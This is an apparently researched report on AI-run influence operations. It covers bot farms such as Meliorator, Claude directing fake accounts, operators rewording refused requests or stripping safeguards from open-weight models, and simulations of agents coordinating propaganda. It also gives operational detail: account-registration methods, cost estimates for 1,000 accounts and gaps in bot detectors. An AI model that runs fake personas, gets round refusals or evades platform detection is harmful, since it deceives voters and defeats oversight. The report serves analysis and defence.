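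Dolphin's name often appeared in the posts, and some contained fragments of instructions Hartford had published on his blog. The instructions promised the model a $2,000 tip each time it obeyed and threatened to kill a kitten each time it refused. Nobody seems to have checked these posts either. The campaign was therefore running on an open-weight model with weakened safeguards more than two years before the officials described the same combination to the Times.

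People still picked the candidates and wrote the model's instructions, one of which was to avoid mentioning Israel. Many banner images matched the profile pictures in theme or style, which suggests that people also designed some of the profiles by hand. It is unclear how posts were chosen for replies, but a script that watched a list of politicians' accounts would have been enough. The bots never answered real users who replied to them.

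By mid-September 2024 the posts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or roughly one reaction for every 23 posts. Linvill and Warren thought the operation was too large and skilled to be the work of a lone enthusiast. They also thought the mix of candidates and issues did not point to a foreign state, and they suspected a domestic campaign.

Chinese models had also been used for this kind of work before. *Green Cicada Network*, published in August 2024 by the Australian security company CyberCX, describes at least 5,000 accounts on X that a single language-model system almost certainly controlled. The system reworded real users' divisive posts and published the results as new posts and replies. CyberCX thought the model probably worked in Chinese, and linked the system to a researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Most of the accounts were dormant,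 and CyberCX inferred from garbled posts that the system was still experimental.

CyberCX wrote that one person with a powerful home computer might be running the whole network with little human oversight. That would imply that the model ran on the operator's own hardware, although CyberCX did not identify the model. Of the earlier cases, this one casts the most doubt on the Times headline, because it may combine a Chinese model, a private machine and very little human work.

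The Green Cicada network later returned. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) described its AI-assisted accounts, which very likely came from China and posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos. The paper came out in February 2026, so Green Cicada could be the Chinese campaign in the Times article. No public evidence connects the two, but the Times gave too little detail to rule it out. If GoLaxy was also building on DeepSeek by 2025, as Brett Goldstein believes, the use of Chinese models is one of the least novel features of the 2026 campaigns.

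### Opening accounts without people

By 2024, a Russian program called Meliorator had already automated the opening of fake accounts and most of the work of running them. The agents in the Times report also opened fake accounts by themselves, which may be the report's most striking detail.

The deputy editor-in-chief of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, organised Meliorator's development in 2022, according to affidavits that the Justice Department released. In 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a group that had access to it, with the Kremlin's approval and money. US authorities searched 968 of its accounts on X, and X suspended those that were still active. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, called the US action "a first", meaning the first disruption of a Russian-sponsored bot farm that used generative AI.

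The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), written with American, Dutch and Canadian partners, explains how the program worked. An operator chose a type of persona, called a "soul" in the software, and filled in as many details as he liked, and Meliorator generated the rest. It then registered the persona on X using an email address on the operators' own server, so that it could read and enter the confirmation code X sent. It also gave the persona an IP address in the country where the persona supposedly lived.

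Another tab, called "thoughts", held ready-made sequences of actions. The operator could use it to make one soul or a group of souls like, share or comment on posts. Some accounts had full profiles and did most of the posting, while others were nearly blank and were used to like posts. The program could answer private messages but generally didn't, because a conversation would have required real-time responses.

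AI did less of this than the phrase "AI-enhanced bot farm" suggests. It produced profile photos and could supply text, but the program relied for photos and biographies on Faker, a free tool that programmers ordinarily use to fill test databases with made-up people. Fixed code handled the registration. The developers also gave every bot the same user agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website, so X could search for that string.

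Meliorator shows that using software to open a network of accounts automatically is not new. An agent's advantage over Meliorator would be its ability to handle unexpected obstacles. If X had replaced the emailed code with a puzzle, Meliorator would have stopped working until a programmer rewrote it, whereas an agent might have solved the puzzle. The officials did not describe an agent overcoming any such obstacle in 2026, so it is unclear whether the agents did anything at the sign-up page that a script could not.

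### Deciding what to like, share and ignore

In Meliorator a person chose the actions, whereas a language model chose them in the influence-for-hire service that Anthropic shut down in 2025. The operator had connected more than a hundred Facebook and X accounts to Claude, and kept a record of each persona in a format that a program could read and update. The Hacker News (2025) reported that each record covered the persona's characteristics, its past engagement and the themes it was supposed to promote.

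In an invented example, one persona is a retired engineer in Rotterdam who worries about heating bills. A newspaper posts a story about gas imports. The program sends Claude the story and the engineer's record, and Claude decides he should comment and writes two sentences in Dutch about his boiler. The program posts them and adds the exchange to his record. If the story were about football, Claude might decide he should do nothing.

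The service ran at least four campaigns. Its accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, criticised European regulation, and backed political figures in Kenya and Albania. They had instructions to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the operator valued lasting relationships over sudden popularity.

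Anthropic published this case in April 2025, so 2026 was not the first time a model decided what accounts did. Anthropic called Claude's role in these decisions "especially novel." The service is also close to an agent, since Claude could use a record of earlier results to make its next choice.

The operator still designed the system and worked with Claude on the personas. Anthropic did not report who had opened the accounts or whether anyone approved Claude's choices. The service used a hosted American model, so the officials' narrower claim about Chinese models does not cover it.

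### The non-Chinese cases of 2026

The nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 cover the same months as the Times article, which makes them a useful comparison. In several of them, people had added Claude to a working newsroom. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used it to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group had created. He also had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president, and asked it which employees to dismiss after scoring their articles. Claude was helping to manage a human propaganda staff rather than replacing it. Anthropic learned of the case from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, and put it in Category Four of the six-step Breakout Scale because the material was broadcast daily on the radio.

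LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran one of two commercial operations that depended more on automation. It had about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the stories. LKM used Claude to write or rewrite the articles in a fixed format that software could publish directly. The network produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical pieces about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Investigators traced the sites to one operator through their shared hosting. Anthropic put the network in Category Two and found no evidence that it had spread beyond its own accounts.

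BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a platform aimed at Malaysian voters, with about a thousand fake X accounts. The software made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their internet addresses. A customer could set how many artificial views a politician's posts received, and someone requested a million for the prime minister. Claude refused some of the work, including a dossier it identified as political defamation, but the operator reworded the requests and kept building.

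Anthropic wrote that the operator used Claude to "engineer and run" the accounts. This could mean that Claude directed them day to day, or that it mainly wrote software that did. In the second case, the accounts would be ordinary bots running software written by Claude. The operation is also too recent to settle who came first, since the operator's fake news site dates from May 2026.

The same Anthropic report describes much greater autonomy in hacking. Criminals ran groups of agents that searched for weaknesses, broke in and stole data from several victims at once, for hours or days, with little supervision. People mostly kept control of choosing targets and making money from the results. If criminals could do this in 2026, a state could quite plausibly have agents open Instagram accounts and post memes, which is easier. But Anthropic did not report an influence operation with comparable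 autonomy, even though it could read the prompts.

### Agents for every stage

The table applies the stage-by-stage checklist to the earlier cases and the 2026 campaigns. An asterisk marks a cell whose only sources are unnamed US officials. For most stages attributed to AI or agents, it is unknown whether a person approved the work.

| Operation | Fake accounts | Goals | Obtaining accounts | Personas | Posts | Distribution | Adjusting |
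|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meliorator, 2022–24 | 968 on X | People | Script | Operator's choices, software fills gaps | Software, partly AI | Script, which people direct | Unknown |
| Clemson's network, 2024 | At least 686 on X | People | Unknown | People, at least in part | AI, apparently unread | Unknown | People changed the model |
| Green Cicada, 2024 | At least 5,000 on X, most dormant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | AI, little oversight | AI system, little oversight | Unknown |
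| Influence-for-hire service, 2025 | Over 100 on X and Facebook | Clients | Unknown | Operator and Claude | Claude | Claude | Unknown |
| LKM Company, 2025 | Over 320 on X | Probably clients | Unknown | Unknown | Claude wrote articles | Unknown | Unknown |
| BBS Bilisim, 2026 | About 1,000 on X | People | Unknown | Unknown | Claude rewrote news | Software built with Claude | People, using a dashboard |
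| IntelEye, 2026 | About 1,000 working | People | Bought, or agents* | Agents* | Agents | Agents | Unknown |
| Iran, 2026 | 35 known | Unknown | Agents* | Agents* | Agents* | Agents* | Unknown |
| China and the unnamed Israeli company, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Agents* | Agents* | Agents* | Agents* | Unknown |

By 2025, each stage of an influence campaign, from obtaining accounts to distributing posts, had been automated in at least one operation. No public record shows a single AI system handling all the stages in the same campaign, so the 2026 campaigns could still be the first to combine them this way. Earlier operations had more accounts. Green Cicada had at least five times IntelEye's number of working accounts, and Meliorator had almost 28 times the number Meta found in the Iranian network.

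The officials claimed that agents handled every stage in 2026 and that this had rarely happened before. The second claim has reasonable support. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed the field in November 2025 and had not seen "compelling evidence" of the sophisticated, large-scale AI operations envisaged in GoLaxy's papers. But they cited AI Forensics, a European non-profit, which attributed more than 80% of the AI content it found in TikTok's top search results to "agentic AI accounts". Those accounts were not necessarily political, and the figure does not show which stages agents handled. Researchers could also have missed a well-run campaign on private hardware.

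The claim that agents handled every stage in 2026 is the weaker one. The officials have not released the evidence for it, and it is wrong about IntelEye if the company bought its accounts, as Maor Sellek said. "One of the first times" may be accurate for the other three campaigns, but nobody outside the investigations can verify that.

"First-of-their-kind" is harder to defend, because a single earlier case would disprove it. If Green Cicada's operator used his Chinese model to open the accounts as well as write the posts, the headline was wrong, because Green Cicada came two years earlier. X may have sign-up records that would show how those 5,000 accounts were created.

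## Why operators used Chinese open-weight models

The four operators in the Times report did not need a Chinese model, since earlier operations had run fake accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and versions of a French model. Only IntelEye, which used DeepSeek, has given anything like a reason. Its co-founder said it was studying models with insufficient safeguards. The other operators' motives must be inferred from what Chinese models offered at the time. Models released in the autumn cannot explain Iran's choice or IntelEye's, because Iran's accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and IntelEye's campaign ran over the summer.

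### Avoiding a provider

An operator who runs a model on his own machines avoids the monitoring that let OpenAI and Anthropic expose whole operations.

Running a large model privately takes far more memory than an ordinary computer has. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released on 10 September, has 552 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 552 gigabytes. Smaller models need less memory but are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top of a general capability index, and the best for a single graphics chip 23 points below.

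Operators can also rent an open-weight model. In October, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 companies that offered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Any of them might monitor its customers, but a customer who lost access at one could use the same prompts with the same model at another, which someone banned from ChatGPT by OpenAI cannot do. It is unclear whether the four operators ran their models privately or rented them.

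Secrecy was probably not the deciding reason Iran and China used Chinese open-weight models. Iranian operators used ChatGPT to invent journalists for the "Bogus Bylines" operation, and the Chinese police user whose colleagues had tried local models still asked ChatGPT to polish his reports.

### Weak safeguards

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how readily three DeepSeek models and four American ones complied with harmful requests, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals,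 Warn Researchers* reports a similar split and says the requests included phishing and malware.

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to win, and the commerce secretary cited the results in calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's later reports include some findings that favour Chinese models, which makes those reports easier to trust.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June 2026 by Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. However, it refused none of ten other tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack but lacked the overtly malicious wording. Kimi K3, which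 the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, also helped with such work when CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These tests mainly cover hacking and, for GLM-5.2, biology, so they are only indirect evidence about propaganda. The GLM-5.2 result is probably more relevant, because requests in an influence campaign often look innocent. A real supporter of Netanyahu might also ask for help writing a comment that praises him. A model has more reason to refuse if the brief says the comments are for a thousand fake accounts.

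People who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards. CAISI notes that this applies to open-weight models "regardless of their robustness", and treats its own compliance figures as a minimum estimate of how easily the models can be misused. An operator with some technical skill could therefore get past the safeguards of an American open-weight model too. Weak safeguards save operators this effort, and they are the best explanation for IntelEye's choice because the company named them as its subject.

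Even occasional refusals could disrupt an automated campaign. If a model refused 6% of the requests behind 10,000 comments a day, the operator would have to catch 600 refusals daily. The cryptocurrency bots of 2023 gave themselves away by posting ChatGPT's refusals. The officials told the Times that most of the operators had disabled the safeguards, and the risk of refusals may be why.

DeepSeek's vulnerability to malicious instructions should also have worried operators. In CAISI's 2025 test, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that derailed them from the user's task. An attacker can hide such instructions in an email or a document that the agent reads. If an agent reads replies on Facebook, a suspicious user could try to make it reveal its own instructions in the same way.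 Chinese models may be becoming less vulnerable, since GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public attacks of this kind that CAISI tried. However, the American hosted models held out longer against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model.

The models' political bias may appeal to China's own operators. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. But CAISI found in December 2025 that answers from another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and only 7% in English. Any operator can also tell a model what to argue.

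### Skill at agent tasks

A model needs little skill to write a comment, but more to navigate a website, notice errors and try again. CAISI has not published a test of running social media accounts, but its software tests require similar persistence. In SWE-Bench Verified, an agent fixes reported faults in real programs, and in PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it rewrites a program in another programming language.

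| Model | Developer's country | Weights | CAISI's report | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | United States | Open | December 2025 | 43% | No score |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | Open | December 2025 | 55% | No score |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Open | December 2025 | 56% | No score |
| GPT-5 | United States | Hosted | December 2025 | 63% | No score |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | May 2026 | 74% | 44% |
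| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | July 2026 | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | Hosted | May 2026 | 81% | 78% |

In late 2025, when Iran may have been preparing its campaign, the Chinese models were clearly better at fixing software than OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. But gpt-oss did better on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, scoring 49.5% to Kimi K2 Thinking's 40%.

Kimi K3 went further in a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Opening an Instagram account and leaving comments takes far fewer steps. But Instagram tries to stop fake accounts, and the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could keep a thousand accounts from being removed.

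### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by three to ten months, depending on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available hosted model first reached each leading open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

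Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like hosted models four to seven months older on hacking tasks. In its May report, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on material close to a public test, which raises its score without making it equally good at other work. CAISI found the same pattern, with DeepSeek V4 Pro 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 behind on PortBench.

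Open-weight models were good enough to direct fake accounts by the time of the 2026 campaigns, even with a ten-month lag behind the leading models. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. An older Claude model was already directing the fake accounts in the influence-for-hire service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025.

Once an operator had decided on an open-weight model, a Chinese one was the likely choice. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight in August 2026, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. If four operators had each picked one of the eight at random, there would have been about a 59% chance, or (7/8)⁴, that all four picked a Chinese model, so their choices need no special explanation. The officials may also have grouped these four campaigns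 together because they used Chinese models, in which case the count is not evidence of what operators prefer.

### What a thousand accounts would cost

Suppose an operator starting today runs 1,000 accounts that each post ten comments a day. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Assume that for each comment the model reads 3,000 tokens (its instructions, the persona's history and the post it's answering) and writes 300, including some reasoning.

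Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, gives DeepSeek's off-peak prices as $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. The model cost the same on OpenRouter on 26 November, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). The daily cost is:

10,000 × (3,000 × $0.15 + 300 × $0.60) ÷ 1,000,000 = $6.30

This cost covers only writing the comments, which an ordinary script then posts. An agent that operates the website has to reread the page after every click. If it takes 20 steps to post each comment, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 150 at each step, the cost is about 50 times higher. The table compares DeepSeek's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small hosted model, at the prices in CAISI's May report.

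| | Model writes, script posts | Agent operates the website |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per comment | 3,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens written per comment | 300 | 3,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, per day | $6.30 | $318 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, per year | $2,300 | $116,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, per day | $36 | $1,635 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, per year | $13,000 | $597,000 |

The agent figures are probably too high, because much of what an agent reads is text it has just read, and providers charge far less for repeated text. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million repeated tokens. If 80% of the text were repeated, the daily cost with DeepSeek would fall from $318 to about $83. All of DeepSeek's prices double at peak hours.

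Prices also change quickly. On OpenRouter, the price of having DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read text rose fivefold between 24 and 26 November. Chinese models have not always been cheaper to use, either. In 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of CAISI's seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. A difference of $30 a day for the writing alone would hardly matter to a government, but the saving on agents that work through websites could matter to a small company.

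The estimate uses the price of a hosted service. An operator who wanted privacy would have to buy or rent a server and pay for it even while the accounts were idle. For a campaign of this size, that could easily cost more than the $6.30.

It also leaves out most of what makes a fake account usable. Platforms may ask for a phone number, and a thousand accounts that connect from one internet address are easy to detect, so the operator has to pay for numbers and proxies. Someone also has to write and repair the software and replace accounts that platforms remove. Free model weights reduce only the cost of generating text, which is the cheapest part of the operation. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents each, the 10,000 accounts that IntelEye says it bought would have cost $5,000, more than the cost of two years of comments from DeepSeek.

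### The argument over open release

Opponents of open release argue that developers cannot recall a released model to stop its misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. AISI, writing about hacking, called the risk "persistent and irreversible". Kyle Chan made much the same point to the Times.

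DeepSeek's experience shows how little control a developer keeps over an open-weight model. In September it retired V4-Flash from its own service and began to phase out V4 Pro, but more than two months later both were still on sale through OpenRouter. DeepSeek was replacing them for commercial reasons, but it would have been no more able to end their use elsewhere if it had discovered that Iran was using them.

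Defenders of open release point out that people also misuse hosted models. The influence-for-hire service ran on Claude, although Anthropic was able to cut off its access. Refusals don't always stop a campaign, since the one against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help. With open release, losing evidence about influence operations may matter more than losing the ability to refuse requests or ban users, because much of what outsiders know about how these campaigns work comes from prompts on hosted models.

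Operators could also use American open-weight models. These did worse than Chinese ones in most of CAISI's tests, but writing political comments does not require the best model available, and the pro-Trump network of 2024 used a model built on French weights. These alternatives weaken the case for restricting Chinese models in particular, but they don't strengthen the case for open release in general, because no one can withdraw an American model's weights after release either.

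Another reply is that platforms remain the main constraint on operators, who need working accounts whichever model writes the posts. The cost estimate supports this. That would change if agents imitated people so well that platforms could no longer find them.

Open models also have benefits that a ban would put at risk. Mozilla, which has promoted open software for decades and is not neutral, gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Baptista and Chen (2026) of Reuters report that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) writes that when the administration was reportedly considering a ban in July, critics said it would stifle innovation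 and encourage monopolies. Uko also notes that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the files.

By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla. The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that in November the administration was considering a milder rule, which would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to state on its website that it uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Such a rule might change what American companies buy, but it would not apply to an operator in Tehran.

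### What Chinese developers have changed

Chinese developers have begun to withhold some of their models' abilities, mainly in hacking. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would wait about two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3 so it could finish security checks and strengthen the model's safeguards. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

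In response to the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI sells access to hosted models, so it gains if governments or customers distrust open ones. The same article suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 test tasks, while the best hosted models averaged 20.

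Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It removed hacking material from the initial training text and later training exercises, but kept the model's general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It also defended open weights as a way for more organisations to inspect and secure their own software. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that Moonshot was unusually frank for a product launch about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks.

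Leaving material out of a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals does not get the missing knowledge back. It is better suited to preventing hacking, which depends on specialised knowledge that a developer can at least try to exclude, than to preventing propaganda, which depends on general abilities. A model that can write a restaurant review in the voice of a retired teacher can write a political comment in the same voice, and one that can book a rehearsal hall online can also fill in Instagram's sign-up form. Moonshot could not remove these abilities without ruining the model for ordinary customers.

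Holding back future models would not do much to prevent influence campaigns either, because the open-weight models that could already write passable political comments in 2024 are still available. A delay is more useful in cybersecurity, where a stronger model may find software flaws that a weaker one misses, and defenders can use the extra time to repair them.

DeepSeek's announcement of V4.1-Flash, published eight days before the Times article, covers speed, price and test scores but not safeguards. In October, China's government proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws, but neither measure would cover a model that writes comments.

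## Experiments on AI agents that coordinate and persuade

The officials told the Times that agents had both written and coordinated their messages, and they feared that someone would use the technology on American voters. Researchers have used simulated social networks to study whether agents can run a campaign together, and have tested whether AI-written arguments change real people's minds.

### A simulated campaign, step by step

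A simulation by researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), the University of Naples and Northwestern University comes closest to what the officials described. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a small imitation of X and filled it with 50 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Ten of the agents were campaign operators and 40 played ordinary users. Each run went as follows:

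1. The researchers gave every ordinary user a profile based on a real Twitter user from the 2020 US election. Half of these users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.
2. They instructed each operator to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only the operators had at the start.
3. In each round, the software showed every agent up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from a random selection of others.
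4. The agent could write a post, reply, re-share something, follow an account or do nothing.
5. The software updated the counts of followers, comments and re-shares, which the agents could use in the next round. A run lasted 50 rounds.

No human chose the agents' actions during a run. The researchers compared three versions of the instructions, with ten runs of each. In one version, the operators received only the goal, and in another they also received their teammates' names. In the most organised version, they also met privately every five rounds. Each operator read figures on the campaign's performance and suggested three tactics, and a separate agent sent the five most popular suggestions back to all of them.

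| Measure | Goal only | Goal and names | Goal, names and meetings | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 83% | 96% | 95% | Not applicable |
| Similarity between posts (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in what accounts re-shared (maximum 1) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | Not applicable |

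Operators given their teammates' names coordinated almost as closely as those that held meetings. One justified a re-share by writing that the post had "already gained engagement from several teammates". The paper concludes that revealing who shares the goal can be enough to produce coordination. The operators did work out how to cooperate, but according to the paper's appendix, the instructions that listed the names also told them that they "must actively coordinate" and that coordination was "not optional".

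The goal-only version is better evidence of coordination without direction, because its instructions contained no such order. If operators had picked accounts at random, about 18% of their re-shares (9 of every 49) would have been of other operators' posts. The actual figure was 83%, probably because the operators were all promoting the same hashtag and kept finding each other's posts.

In the university's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, Ballon (2026) imagines such agents working "without a single human being in the loop". In the simulation, people set the goal and supplied the accounts and personas. The agents handled three of the six stages by writing the posts, distributing them and adjusting to results.

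The pattern held in a larger run with 100 operators and 400 ordinary users. But it depended on a fairly capable model. With smaller models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, agents often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted the context. The simulated platform had no moderators and never suspended anyone. One account in five belonged to the campaign, far more than on a real platform.

### The "AI swarms" argument

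In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They say a swarm could map a community, learn its slang, test many versions of a message and stay for years.

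The paper is a forecast and does not document an actual swarm. Its 22 authors call the harms "conditional claims" that depend partly on whether platforms reward coordinated posting.

Schroeder and Cha also worked on a much larger simulation, described in *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Its campaigns used 1,000 operators and 10,000 simulated civilians and ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. An AI manager guided the operators through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared it with 13 matching runs without operators. They also completed a run with 10,000 operators and 100,000 civilians to show the system could work at that size.

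The researchers measured each civilian's opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. Whenever a civilian came across a relevant post, a language model rated it, and a formula changed the opinion:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

Direction is the sign of the change, and confidence is the rating model's certainty. The campaigns raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130, compared with the runs without operators. Another campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336.

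Olejnik and colleagues stress that these figures do not estimate an effect on people. They chose the update rate, and doubling it would have roughly doubled the results. The more useful finding is that an open-weight model can direct 10,000 agents through a long campaign on a simulated platform, which makes the "hundreds of agents" in the Times report technically unremarkable.

It is less clear that many accounts persuade better than one. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) reports 448 trials with seven small open-weight models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Each trial had 12 simulated users, who saw a campaign's posts from either one account or four. The number of posts was the same in both cases.

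Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. On a scale from −3 to +3, they moved opinions 0.057 points more than a single account did in the four main models, and 0.040 points less in three larger models. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The result suggests that extra accounts help mainly by reaching more people. But each simulated user saw only one campaign post per round, so the experiment did not test what happens when fifty accounts agree under the same post.

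### Getting past platform defences

In all three simulations, agents started with working accounts. On a real platform, they would have to get those accounts and keep them. Anthropic's test on a mock platform with moderators came closer to these conditions, but its moderators may not have been as good as Instagram's.

Other researchers have tested bot-detection software. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that some detectors are more than 98% accurate on traditional bots, but that bots are harder to tell from people the more they use language models. Neither finding measures how long an agent's account would survive on X or TikTok.

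Even 98% accuracy would be too low for automatic removal. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are bots, and that a detector correctly classifies 98% of bots and 98% of people. It would catch 980 bots and wrongly flag 19,980 people, so about 95% of the flagged accounts would be genuine. Platforms therefore need further evidence before they act, which gives the bots' operators time.

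*TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that uses an account's profile, its writing and how well a record of its actions compresses. A computer can shorten a repetitive sequence such as "post, share, share, post, share, share" more than a varied one, so a high compression ratio suggests automation. Agents that pause and change their habits would be harder to detect this way.

AI agents would find it harder to hide their coordination. The operators in the USC simulation wrote posts that were much more alike than ordinary users' posts, and they re-shared the same material about three times as consistently. The researchers told Ballon that platforms should look for such patterns across accounts. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to learn to imitate genuine grassroots movements, but an operator who makes his accounts more independent may lose some of the benefit of coordinating them. Luca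 Luceri, one of the USC researchers, said another obstacle is that removing bots aggressively could shrink a platform's count of active users, which its business depends on.

### Changing minds in conversation

Two large studies published in December 2025 found that chatbots can change political opinions. In one, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025, *Nature*), people talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That was roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.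 The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

Scientific American reported that the largest shift came in a separate experiment with 500 people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a scholar's notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

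In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive by testing 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size mattered less; Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the gain at about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power.

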